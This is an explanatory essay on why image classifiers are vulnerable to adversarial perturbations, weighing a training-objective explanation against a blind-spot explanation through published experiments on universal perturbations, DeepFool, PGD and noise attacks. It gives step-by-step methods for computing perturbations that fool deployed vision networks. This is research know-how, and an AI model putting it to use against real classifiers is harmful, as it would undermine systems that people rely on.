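# Is adversarial vulnerability a product of ImageNet-style training or a defect in image classifiers?

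## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows, choosing from a fixed list. Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants a computer tunes on labelled examples. They are accurate on ordinary photographs, but someone with access to a network's constants can compute a faint pattern that, when added to a photograph of a dog, changes the network's answer to "ostrich" while the dog looks the same to a person. Such a pattern is called an adversarial perturbation. An image-specific perturbation targets one photograph, while a universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the answer on a large share of all photographs.

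Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial vulnerability. According to the mismatch explanation, it follows from training for accuracy on a labelled benchmark, especially ImageNet, because that goal differs from the goal of real vision. According to the blind-spot explanation, the learned function contains errors that don't correspond to any predictive pattern in the data. The disagreement matters in practice because a better training method might remove blind spots without lowering benchmark accuracy. If the mismatch explanation is right, however, the patterns that make the network vulnerable also contribute to that accuracy, so removing them should reduce it.

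### What a classifier computes

A colour photograph enters the network as a list of numbers, three per pixel, giving the brightness of red, green and blue. A photograph 227 pixels on a side has 154,587 numbers. The network multiplies, adds and clips these numbers through many layers and ends with one score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the network's prediction.

Training needs probabilities, and the softmax function supplies them. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ the probability of class $c$ is

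$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Suppose there are three classes, dog, wolf and ostrich, with logits 4, 3 and 1. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 71%, 26% and 4% after rounding. If the photograph's label is "dog", the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_{\text{dog}}$, which is about 0.35 here. Training computes how a small change to each constant would change this loss, adjusts all the constants in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over a million or more labelled photographs. Finding a perturbation uses the same kind of calculation, but holds the constants fixed and changes the pixels. Lowering the dog logit by 0.6 and raising the wolf logit by 0.6 is enough to change the answer to wolf.

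Two properties of this loss recur in the dispute. First, training evaluates it only on the training photographs, or on mild alterations of them such as crops, so it does not directly constrain how the classifier treats other images that are almost identical to these. Second, the loss never reaches zero, because a larger lead for the correct logit always lowers it. Using any pixel pattern that helps predict the label can therefore lower the loss, whether or not a person would count that pattern as part of the dog.

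### What the ImageNet challenge asked

ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs, and from 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest using part of it. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, say the contest aimed to estimate what photographs contain "for the purpose of retrieval and automatic annotation". The organisers fixed 1,000 non-overlapping categories and attached exactly one label to each image. For the 2012 round, ImageNet (2012) supplied 1.2 million training images, plus 150,000 photographs from Flickr and other search engines for validation and testing.

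Each image has only one label, so a classifier that answers "apple" for a photograph labelled "strawberry" is marked wrong even if the photograph contains both. The contest therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five guesses matches the label, and top-1 error is the share for which the most confident guess doesn't match. The organisers also tried a measure that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 error.

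Progress on this number made deep networks famous. Russakovsky and colleagues report a winning top-5 error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered a network with 60 million trainable parameters and reached 16.4%, while the runner-up reached 26.2%. *Deep Image* (2015) compares the best 2014 result, 6.66%, with a human error rate of 5.1%. The puzzle is that a network can come within two percentage points of a person on this test and still classify a dog as an ostrich because of a pattern nobody can see.

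### How large, toward what, and against which network

A perturbation $\delta$ turns the image $x$ into $x + \delta$. The norm bound $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$, which could otherwise replace the image with a picture of something else. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the length of $\delta$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, may not exceed $\varepsilon$. In high dimension, a perturbation can be small under the $\ell_\infty$ norm but large under the $\ell_2$ norm. For example, changing each of 154,587 values by one brightness level is invisible, yet the change has an $\ell_2$ length of about 393 levels.

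Both norms are imperfect proxies for whether a person would notice the change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the $\ell_\infty$ bound in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and say that fuller notions of perceptual similarity still need to be worked out.

The direction of an adversarial perturbation matters far more than its size. Early results on handwritten digits, which Cosma Shalizi copied into reading-group slides in November 2014 (*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*), show this. Adversarial perturbations with a typical change of 0.063 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a typical change of 0.1 left it at 51%. The dispute is about what makes the adversarial directions special.

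An untargeted attack succeeds when it changes the label to any other class, and the fooling rate is the share of images on which this happens. A targeted attack succeeds only when the label changes to a class chosen in advance, and the attack success rate is the share of images on which it does. A high fooling rate can include many minor changes, because the 1,000 classes include many dog breeds and a switch from one terrier to another counts as much as a switch from terrier to container ship. Moving most images to one chosen class is harder and gives more information about what the pattern represents in the network.

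Transfer occurs when a perturbation computed on one network also causes errors in another. Researchers have known about it since the earliest work on adversarial examples, and any explanation of adversarial vulnerability has to account for it.

### Two ways to compute a perturbation

Most experiments in this dispute use one of two methods, or a method built from them. Both require the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease a given score.

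Projected gradient descent (PGD) fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the most damage within it. In the $\ell_\infty$ version:

1. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the photograph.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
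5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's constants and $y$ for the correct label. A targeted version lowers the loss for the chosen class instead. Taking a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image gives an older and cruder attack, the fast gradient sign method.

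PGD can get stuck at a perturbation that is effective but not the most effective. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several small images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence for small images but not proof, so robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly within the norm bound, always means accuracy under the strongest known attack, and a stronger attack can only lower it. They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which each step finds an effective perturbation for each image and then adjusts the network to give the correct label anyway.

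DeepFool turns the question round. It fixes the outcome, a changed label, and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a case that has an exact answer. If a classifier's score is a linear function $w^\top x + b$ and the sign of the score decides the class, the border between the classes is flat, and the shortest way across is straight along $w$. A real network has curved borders, so the method treats it as linear for one step at a time:

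1. At the current image, compute every logit and its gradient.
2. For each rival class $k$, estimate the distance to its border with the current class $c$ as $|f_k - f_c| \,/\, \lVert \nabla f_k - \nabla f_c \rVert_2$, the gap between the two logits divided by how fast that gap can close.
3. Step straight to the nearest border.
4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new position.
5. Add up the steps and lengthen the total by 2%, to land just across the border.

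DeepFool is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest possible perturbation, but the perturbations it finds are small. On two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, their average length was 0.27% and 0.19% of the length of the image itself. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is less than one brightness level out of 256. The fast gradient sign method needed 3.5% and 4.7% on the same networks. A small network for handwritten digits required a DeepFool perturbation of about 20%, so the ImageNet networks were roughly a hundred times more fragile on this measure. The digit images are also far smaller and the ten digits far easier to tell apart, so the comparison does not show whether ImageNet is responsible for the gap.

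### The two explanations at full strength

The phrase "blind spots" comes from the paper that introduced adversarial examples, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They searched for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that would make a network assign an image to a chosen class, and found imperceptible ones for the networks they tried. The same perturbations also fooled, at rates well above chance, networks with different settings and even networks trained on a different set of images. They concluded that deep networks have "intrinsic blind spots", whose structure depends on the data distribution in some non-obvious way. Retellings often omit the second half of that conclusion, which ties the blind spots to the data.

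The stronger claim is that the vulnerable directions predict nothing, and a linear classifier shows how this could happen. Plain gradient descent changes the weights $w$ only by adding and subtracting multiples of the training images. If no training image has any component along some direction $v$, the weights' component along $v$ keeps its random initial value. Test photographs from the same source have no component along $v$ either, so this leftover value doesn't affect the test score. But an attacker can change the classifier's answer at will by adding a little of $v$ to an image, even though $v$ carries no information about what the image shows. This is an idealisation, because real photographs vary at least slightly in most directions and deep networks are not linear. Still, it shows how a classifier could be right on every real photograph and wrong on images almost identical to each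 one.

Transfer is hard to explain on this view, because random leftover defects should differ from one network to the next. Defenders reply that similar architectures trained by similar methods may make similar mistakes. That reply seems fair, since transfer is evidence against defects unique to one network but not against defects that networks share.

The mismatch explanation draws on several writers who did not all blame the same thing. On this view, a benchmark rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including fine textures and faint regularities that people ignore or cannot see. A perturbation that reverses those patterns removes real evidence for "dog" and adds it for "ostrich", by the only standard of evidence used in training. The network's output is therefore reasonable for the task it was trained on, which people had mistaken for a different task.

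Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, come close to this. They argue that networks and human vision use the same image data differently, and that adversarial vulnerability "is simply the name given to this disparity". Their evidence comes from experiments on the directions in image space that networks use to classify. They studied networks trained on several datasets, including ImageNet, and attribute the vulnerability to the simple way that current networks respond to features. They do not single out the ImageNet objective as the cause.

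Shalizi's slides contain an earlier, partial version of the mismatch explanation, which he labelled speculative. He suggests that ten million images leave enormous gaps in a space with so many dimensions, and that training to do well on such images does not require small-scale continuity in the gaps, so "the network is doing exactly what it's designed to do". An objective that does not constrain the gaps permits arbitrary errors there, which is also how blind spots would arise. The full mismatch explanation needs the objective to *reward* the reliance that attackers exploit. Much of the confusion in this debate seems to come from failing to distinguish permitting errors from rewarding that reliance.

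### Four claims inside the mismatch explanation

Stated so that experiments can get at it, the mismatch explanation makes four claims:

1. Perturbations act on the same evidence that the network uses to classify ordinary images.
2. That evidence predicts the labels of real images, including images the network has never met.
3. The training objective causes the network to rely on it. The architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the constants) and the sheer number of input dimensions do not.
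4. A system trained for real vision would not rely on it.

The claim about shared evidence is not trivially true. Every successful perturbation moves the logits by definition, but it could move them along directions like $v$ above, which play no part in classifying photographs. The pure blind-spot explanation contradicts both the claim that the evidence is shared and the claim that it predicts labels.

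Showing that classifiers use the evidence and that it is predictive would still leave the cause open. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, points out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth cannot be the only cause. This doesn't show that the training objective is responsible, because a linear classifier also has many inputs, which could also explain the weakness. If the score is $w^\top x$ and every pixel value may move by $\varepsilon$, the attacker can shift the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With 154,587 terms, that sum can become large even if each term is small. A member of Shalizi's reading group raised a related geometric concern that in very high dimension most points may lie close to some decision border, whatever the classifier learned. Showing that the objective is the cause requires changing it while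 holding everything else fixed.

The claim about real vision is the hardest to test, partly because "real vision" is vague. Wang and colleagues offer one way to make it exact, in a theoretical framework that Jetley and colleagues summarise. If a human judge is the oracle, a classifier can be both accurate and robust relative to that oracle only if it uses exactly the same features. This is a much stricter condition than "not relying on faint predictive patterns". Human vision may also have adversarial directions that nobody has found, because nobody can compute gradients for the human visual system.

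The answer may also differ between perturbations, or between parts of the same one. A perturbation is a sum of components, and some could carry evidence that predicts labels while others exploit artifacts of training. Both explanations would then be partly right, and researchers would still need to measure how much of the damage each component does.

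## How universal perturbations are computed and what they do

DeepFool finds a small push that changes a network's answer on one photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, used it as a component in a search for one pattern that changes the answer on most photographs. The pattern $v$ has to meet two conditions. Its size must stay within the norm bound, and the label must change, $\hat k(x+v) \neq \hat k(x)$, on at least a chosen share of images. The algorithm builds $v$ from a sample of photographs:

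1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Take the next photograph $x_i$ and add the current $v$. If the label has already changed, move on to the next photograph.
3. If it has not, run DeepFool from $x_i + v$ to find the smallest extra push $\Delta v_i$ that changes the label.
4. Add that push to $v$ and project the sum back inside the norm bound. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, projection shrinks the whole pattern to the permitted length.
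5. After the last photograph, measure the fooling rate on the sample. If it is below the target, go through the photographs again.

These steps are not guaranteed to succeed. If the push for a goldfish and the push for a church pointed in unrelated directions, each addition would dilute the others after projection, and the fooling rate would stall at a low level. The procedure's success is therefore a finding about the networks.

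The bounds were 10 brightness levels per pixel value under $\ell_\infty$ and a length of 2,000 under $\ell_2$. The average validation photograph has an $\ell_2$ length of about 50,000, so the pattern is about 4% as long as the image. People mostly don't notice a pattern this faint, but relative to the image it is more than ten times as long as the perturbations DeepFool needed for single photographs on CaffeNet.

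### Fooling rates and transfer

The sample contained 10,000 ImageNet training photographs, ten per class, and the test used all 50,000 validation photographs. The six networks ranged from CaffeNet, a close variant of the 2012 Toronto network, to the much deeper ResNet-152. Each row below gives the fooling rates, in per cent, on all six networks for a pattern computed on one of them under the $\ell_\infty$ bound. The last column gives the fooling rate on that same network under the $\ell_2$ bound.

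| Computed on | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Own network, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 71.8 | 48.4 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 87.0 |
| CaffeNet | 74.0 | 93.3 | 47.7 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 | 85.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 45.5 | 82.0 |
| VGG-16 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 90.3 |
| VGG-19 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 58.0 | 84.5 |
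| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 84.0 | 88.5 |

The rates on the validation photographs were within 2.4 percentage points of the rates on the sample, so the algorithm had hardly overfitted. Even when computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, the pattern for GoogLeNet changed the label on more than 30% of the validation set. It therefore can't work by exploiting each class separately.

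A pattern fools other networks less often than the one it was computed for, but the rate never falls below 39%. Transfer is strongest between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. That fits the suggestion that similar architectures make similar mistakes, but it is equally consistent with the networks relying on the same image features. All six networks learned from the same photographs and labels, so the table can't distinguish between these explanations.

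On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 2,000 changed 85% of labels, while a random vector of the same length changed 10%. An adversarial perturbation computed for one photograph and added to all the others also changed far fewer labels than the universal perturbation, as did the sum of many such single-photograph perturbations.

Random noise is so weak because a random vector in a space of $d$ dimensions has only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along any particular direction. It must therefore be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to cross the same border. For these networks, that means a length of roughly 20,000, ten times that of the universal pattern. If the borders near different photographs had unrelated orientations, the best universal pattern would need to be about as long as the random noise.

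### What universality rules out

Universal perturbations are strong evidence against the idea that a classifier's blind spots are isolated pockets scattered through image space. An image-specific perturbation might exploit a quirk of the learned function, a small pocket of wrong answers near one photograph, but a universal perturbation can't depend on an accident of one image. Even the least successful $\ell_\infty$ pattern in the table, tested on the network it was computed for, changed the label on nearly 39,000 of 50,000 unrelated photographs.

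Universal perturbations don't rule out the blind-spot explanation. In the linear classifier with a leftover weight along an unused direction, adding a vector in that direction shifts every image's score by the same amount, so that vector is also a universal perturbation. Universality shows that the weakness is systematic, but it doesn't establish whether the pattern is evidence of anything.

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) argues that universal perturbations behave like image features, with the photographs acting as background noise, while image-specific perturbations themselves behave like noise. If so, an explanation of one kind of perturbation may not apply to the other.

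### Dominant labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also checked which labels replaced the old ones, which a fooling rate doesn't measure. For GoogLeNet, they drew a graph with one node per class and an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ whenever the perturbation moved most images of class $i$ to label $j$. The graph consisted of separate clusters, and in each cluster nearly all the arrows led to a single label that nobody had chosen in advance. The researchers called these dominant labels.

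The convergence of wrong answers on a few labels suggests that the pattern adds something that raises the network's scores for those labels, whatever the photograph shows. If the pattern only destroyed what the network used to recognise a dog or a church, we would expect the wrong answers to scatter. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesised instead that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space and are therefore easy to reach, but they did not measure the regions. The two explanations are compatible, because a class that the network identifies by a common texture might well occupy a large region.

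The patterns aren't unique, since shuffling the sample photographs gave a different one each time. Any two of the five patterns computed for GoogLeNet had a normalised inner product of at most 0.1, which makes them almost perpendicular. But the five look alike, and a textured pattern can be nearly perpendicular to a slightly shifted copy of itself, so the low inner products don't prove that the patterns exploit different weaknesses.

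The weakness is hard to patch. The same researchers computed ten patterns for VGG-F, added one at random to about half of the training photographs, and trained the network for five more passes. A freshly computed pattern then fooled the network on 76.2% of the validation set, down from 93.7%. A second round raised the rate to 80.0%, and no later round brought it below 76.2%.

### The shared subspace of boundary normals

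To find out what the borders around different photographs have in common, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues went back to image-specific perturbations. The smallest push $r(x)$ that changes the label of $x$ meets the border at a right angle, so its direction records how the border is oriented near that photograph. They scaled each push to length one and set the results side by side as the columns of a matrix:

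$$N = \left[ \frac{r(x_1)}{\lVert r(x_1)\rVert_2} \;\dots\; \frac{r(x_n)}{\lVert r(x_n)\rVert_2} \right].$$

The singular values of $N$ show how many independent directions are needed to describe these columns. If the columns were all parallel, as they would be for a linear classifier with two classes, only one singular value would be nonzero. If they pointed in random directions, the singular values would decline slowly. CaffeNet's singular values dropped quickly, unlike those of a matrix of random unit vectors. Most of the normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

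To test this directly, the researchers picked a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and added it to photographs not used to compute the subspace. It changed the label on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. The algorithm reaches 85% because it searches for the best direction instead of using a random one. The subspace also explains why a few hundred photographs are enough to compute a universal perturbation, because the directions that the borders share can be found from that many. The same group later connected universal perturbations to the curvature of the borders as well.

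Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, did a similar experiment on a small network for handwritten digits. Random vectors from the span of five singular vectors fooled the network on an average of 36% of images. The average was 1.7% for an adversarially trained network, and they concluded that such networks have no adversarial directions shared across images. The 1.7% alone is weak support for this, because an adversarially trained network resists most small perturbations, shared or not. Its singular values also declined more slowly, which is better evidence.

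The shared directions could be those along which photographs of different classes really differ, or they could be defects common to the whole function. The measurement would look the same in both cases.

### The simpler version with projected gradient descent

Later work mostly drops DeepFool and optimises the pattern directly. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, state the targeted version as

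$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ L(f(x+\delta), t) \right],$$

where $t$ is the class chosen in advance, $f$ gives the logits and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The steps are those of targeted PGD, except that each step uses the average gradient over a batch of 128 or 256 photographs, all carrying the same $\delta$.

The averaging makes the result universal because pixel changes that help on some photographs but hurt on others cancel out, leaving only those that help on most. The untargeted version raises the average loss for the network's original labels instead. Park and colleagues note that untargeted patterns generally push most images toward the same class anyway, so the two versions may not differ much in kind.

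This plain method is considerably stronger than the original algorithm. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, ran both on the same networks with 10,000 photographs and a bound of 10 levels. On ResNet-152, the original algorithm reached 57.4% and the gradient method 90.3%. The original paper reported 84.0% for its algorithm. Different trained copies of the network or a different stopping point might explain the gap between 57.4% and 84.0%, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact values from 2016.

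Zhang and colleagues' own method adds a step before each update of the pattern, slightly adjusting both the network's parameters and the photographs to make the network more certain of its original answers. It then updates the pattern to fool the network under these harder conditions. This helps mainly when there is little data. With 500 photographs, the plain gradient method fooled ResNet-152 on only 18.9% of images, while theirs reached 83.9%. The low rates that earlier methods got from small samples were therefore due more to poor optimisation than to a need for thousands of photographs.

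### Patterns made without photographs

Some methods use no photographs. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) traces them to Fast Feature Fool, a 2017 method that searches for a pattern that by itself produces the largest possible activations (the numbers that units in the network pass on) in every layer. The objective doesn't refer to any class. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) developed the idea further, and perturbations made with the same kind of objective also caused errors in networks that outline objects or estimate depth. Those tasks don't involve choosing among 1,000 names, though networks for them are often first trained on ImageNet.

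Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, found that a network classified one of their patterns, shown as an image by itself, as "safe", but classified enlarged crops of it as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their method therefore adds random noise to the unfinished pattern, cuts out and enlarges pieces of the result, and uses those pieces in place of photographs. The table compares fooling rates, in per cent, at the 10-level bound, each measured on the network used to compute the pattern.

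| Method | Photographs | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm, run again by Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 | 84.3 | 55.0 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Plain gradient method | 10,000 | 96.3 | 86.1 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 90.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 | 97.2 | 93.3 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 92.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 500 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 83.9 |
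| Fast Feature Fool | none | 80.9 | 56.4 | 47.1 | 43.6 | – |
| Lee and colleagues | none | 91.8 | 81.4 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 85.7 |

Using photographs to compute a perturbation still makes it more effective against the network it was computed on, but not necessarily against other networks. A pattern that Lee and colleagues computed on VGG-16 without photographs fooled ResNet-152 on 74.1% of images, compared with 49.0% for the best competing method that used photographs.

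"Data-free" is a slightly generous description. Lee and colleagues chose their method's settings on ImageNet training images, and Gupta and colleagues point out that Fast Feature Fool stops when the fooling rate on a held-out set stops rising. Gupta and colleagues' own method has no such loophole. They delete the non-linear steps from a network, which leaves one large linear map with a row of weights $u_j$ for each class $j$. The pattern against class $j$ is then

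$$\delta_j = \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\left( \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq j} u_i - u_j \right),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. It needs no photographs, no iteration and no settings, but it works against one class at a time, so the attacker must know what the photograph shows. On five ImageNet networks it fooled between 34% and 52%, against 8–10% for random noise. The rate varied enormously by class: on VGG-16 it was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37.

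These results place the weakness in the network's parameters, where an attacker can find it without seeing any photographs. The photographs still contribute to the weakness, because the network learned its parameters from them. A unit that responds strongly to coral-like texture probably does so because that texture helped predict a label, and a pattern that activates the unit as strongly as possible will then affect the network much as coral does. The crops in Lee and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because a classifier with 1,000 fixed labels has to assign one to every image.

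### Procedural noise

Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, also did without the network's weights. They used two methods from computer graphics that generate textures from four adjustable numbers. Perlin noise blends random slopes on a grid into smooth swirls, which a sine function then turns into bands. Gabor noise scatters many small striped blobs over the image. They generated 1,000 random patterns of each type, limited each pattern to changing pixel values by at most 16 levels, and added the patterns to 5,000 validation photographs.

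Their measure counts every answer that differs from the true label, including errors the network makes without any perturbation, so it runs higher than a fooling rate. Inception v3 was wrong on 22.3% of the unaltered photographs. The median pattern of unstructured random noise raised this to 27.0%, the median Gabor pattern to 49.1% and the median Perlin pattern to 57.7%. With one Perlin pattern added, VGG-19 was wrong on 86.7% of the photographs, ResNet-50 on 77.4% and Inception v3 on 73.2%. The same pattern raised the error rate of a network with extra training on adversarial images from 20.1% to 45.9%.

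Perlin and Gabor patterns can fool a network without any knowledge of it, which is hard to explain by defects that arise by chance in one training run. Co and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to low-level features, partly because the filters that networks learn in their early layers resemble Gabor stripes. That is plausible, although the argument relies largely on visual resemblance. The wrong labels were also distributed differently from those produced by optimised patterns. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns and 90% of the Gabor patterns, the most common wrong label covered no more than about a tenth of the images. There were exceptions, such as a Gabor pattern for which 37.8% of the fooled images were labelled "window screen", but most of these textures seem to obscure the evidence in the photograph without adding much evidence for any one class.

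This fits the mismatch explanation poorly, or at least shows that it is incomplete. Ordinary training photographs rarely have a faint swirl over the whole scene, so training did little to make the networks insensitive to one. The training objective allowed this weakness, but the noise experiments don't show whether the objective also rewarded the underlying reliance on texture.

### Newer classifiers

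The networks in the original experiments date from 2012 to 2015. Researchers keep attacking them because new results can then be easily compared with old ones, so the 2025 figures above, up to 98.4%, mostly reflect better attacks on the same networks. Lee and colleagues also tested four other networks, again without using photographs to compute the patterns. Each pattern fooled the network it was computed for on 77.6% of images for ResNet-50, 85.8% for DenseNet-121, 90.4% for MobileNet-v3 and 65.4% for Inception-v3. When a pattern computed for one of the four was used against another, it worked on 42% to 71% of images.

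All of these are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. Zhang and colleagues computed patterns on four transformers and tested them on five convolutional networks. The average fooling rate was 54.6% for patterns from ViT-B, 50.0% from ViT-L, 53.1% from DeiT-S and 39.5% from DeiT-B. The weakness these patterns exploit therefore can't be specific to networks that use sliding filters.

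The opposite direction appears to be harder. According to *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), recent studies have found that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have limits against vision transformers. Transformers are not immune, however. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a single pattern that transfers across several models that process microscope images of tissue and did not learn from ImageNet's labels. Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, fooled four transformers with adversarial patches at rates from 40% to 99.97%, but a patch is plainly visible and the task was only to tell whether a person was present. Neither result gives a fooling rate for a transformer trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes under the 10-level bound, so neither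 can be compared directly with the 2016 results.

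## What ImageNet training rewards and what it leaves out

Universal perturbations fool both convolutional networks and vision transformers, although the two designs work quite differently. Researchers trained most of these classifiers with the same objective, which was to lower the cross-entropy loss on photographs with one label each. According to the mismatch explanation, that objective causes the vulnerability, so evaluating the explanation requires knowing exactly what the loss rewards.

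The simplest case has two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a linear score $s = w^\top x$. The cross-entropy loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$. If every weight starts at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes the weight of feature $i$ in proportion to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\,x_i\,],$$

which measures how closely the feature goes together with the label in the training images. Nothing else about the feature enters the formula. A dog's ear and a faint regularity in the grain of the photograph gain weight by the same rule. Later steps are more complicated, because features that carry the same information compete, but a feature that adds anything the others lack still lowers the loss.

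If test accuracy is the only measure, a pattern that people never notice is a legitimate way to tell classes apart. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay by Zack M. Davis on the forum LessWrong, compares this to software testing, where the tests are at fault if passing them doesn't guarantee the behaviour the designers wanted.

Training evaluates the loss only on the training images, so a classifier isn't penalized for giving different answers to two images that look identical if one of them isn't in the training set. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives a reason to call this a fault. A digital photograph usually stores 256 brightness levels and discards anything finer, so a change smaller than one level can't be evidence about the scene. This argument covers only perturbations smaller than one level, because a camera does record larger changes, such as a change of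 10 levels.

In an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, which Davis recounts, a network learned to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 10 million new ones. Yet its decision boundary was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, so some points on the spheres were on the wrong side of it. Training had not rewarded these errors, which were too rare to affect the loss.

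### A worked example with weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial dataset in which rewarding accuracy is enough to produce the vulnerability. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. An image has $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. When $\eta$ is small, a single feature carries almost no information about the label.

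Suppose $d = 150{,}528$, the number of values in a colour image 224 pixels on a side, and $\eta = 0.01$. Guessing the label from the sign of one feature succeeds 50.4% of the time. The average of all the features also has mean $\eta y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.0026. The sign of the average is therefore correct with probability

$$\Phi(\eta\sqrt{d}) = \Phi(3.88) \approx 99.995\%,$$

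where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Subtracting $2\eta = 0.02$ from every feature, a fiftieth of a feature's standard deviation, gives the features of a positive image a mean of $-0.01$, the same as those of a negative image. Accuracy on the positive class then falls to $\Phi(-3.88)$, about 0.005%. The attacker subtracts the same vector from every positive image, so they don't need to see the image first. If the 0.02 changes have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and the average of the features typically moves by only 2% of its own standard deviation. Real networks show a similar gap between adversarial perturbations and random noise.

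This vector doesn't fool the classifier on negative images, because it pushes them further onto the negative side. It changes about half of all answers, the most one vector can do here. The limit would be higher with many classes, because a pattern that adds evidence for one class raises that class's score on every photograph and so could move most images from the other classes into it. The result would resemble the dominant labels in the GoogLeNet experiments.

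The full model also has one strong feature, $x_1$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the label, say, 95% of the time. A small perturbation can't change its sign, so a classifier that used only $x_1$ would be 95% accurate with or without an attack. Cross-entropy training doesn't produce that classifier. After one gradient step from zero, $x_1$ has 90 times the weight of any weak feature, but the weak features together contribute about 17 times as much to the score as $x_1$ does.

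Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every classifier on this data, linear or not. If $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature and the classifier's accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, then its accuracy under perturbations of $2\eta$ per feature is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate can be right on at most 19% of attacked images.

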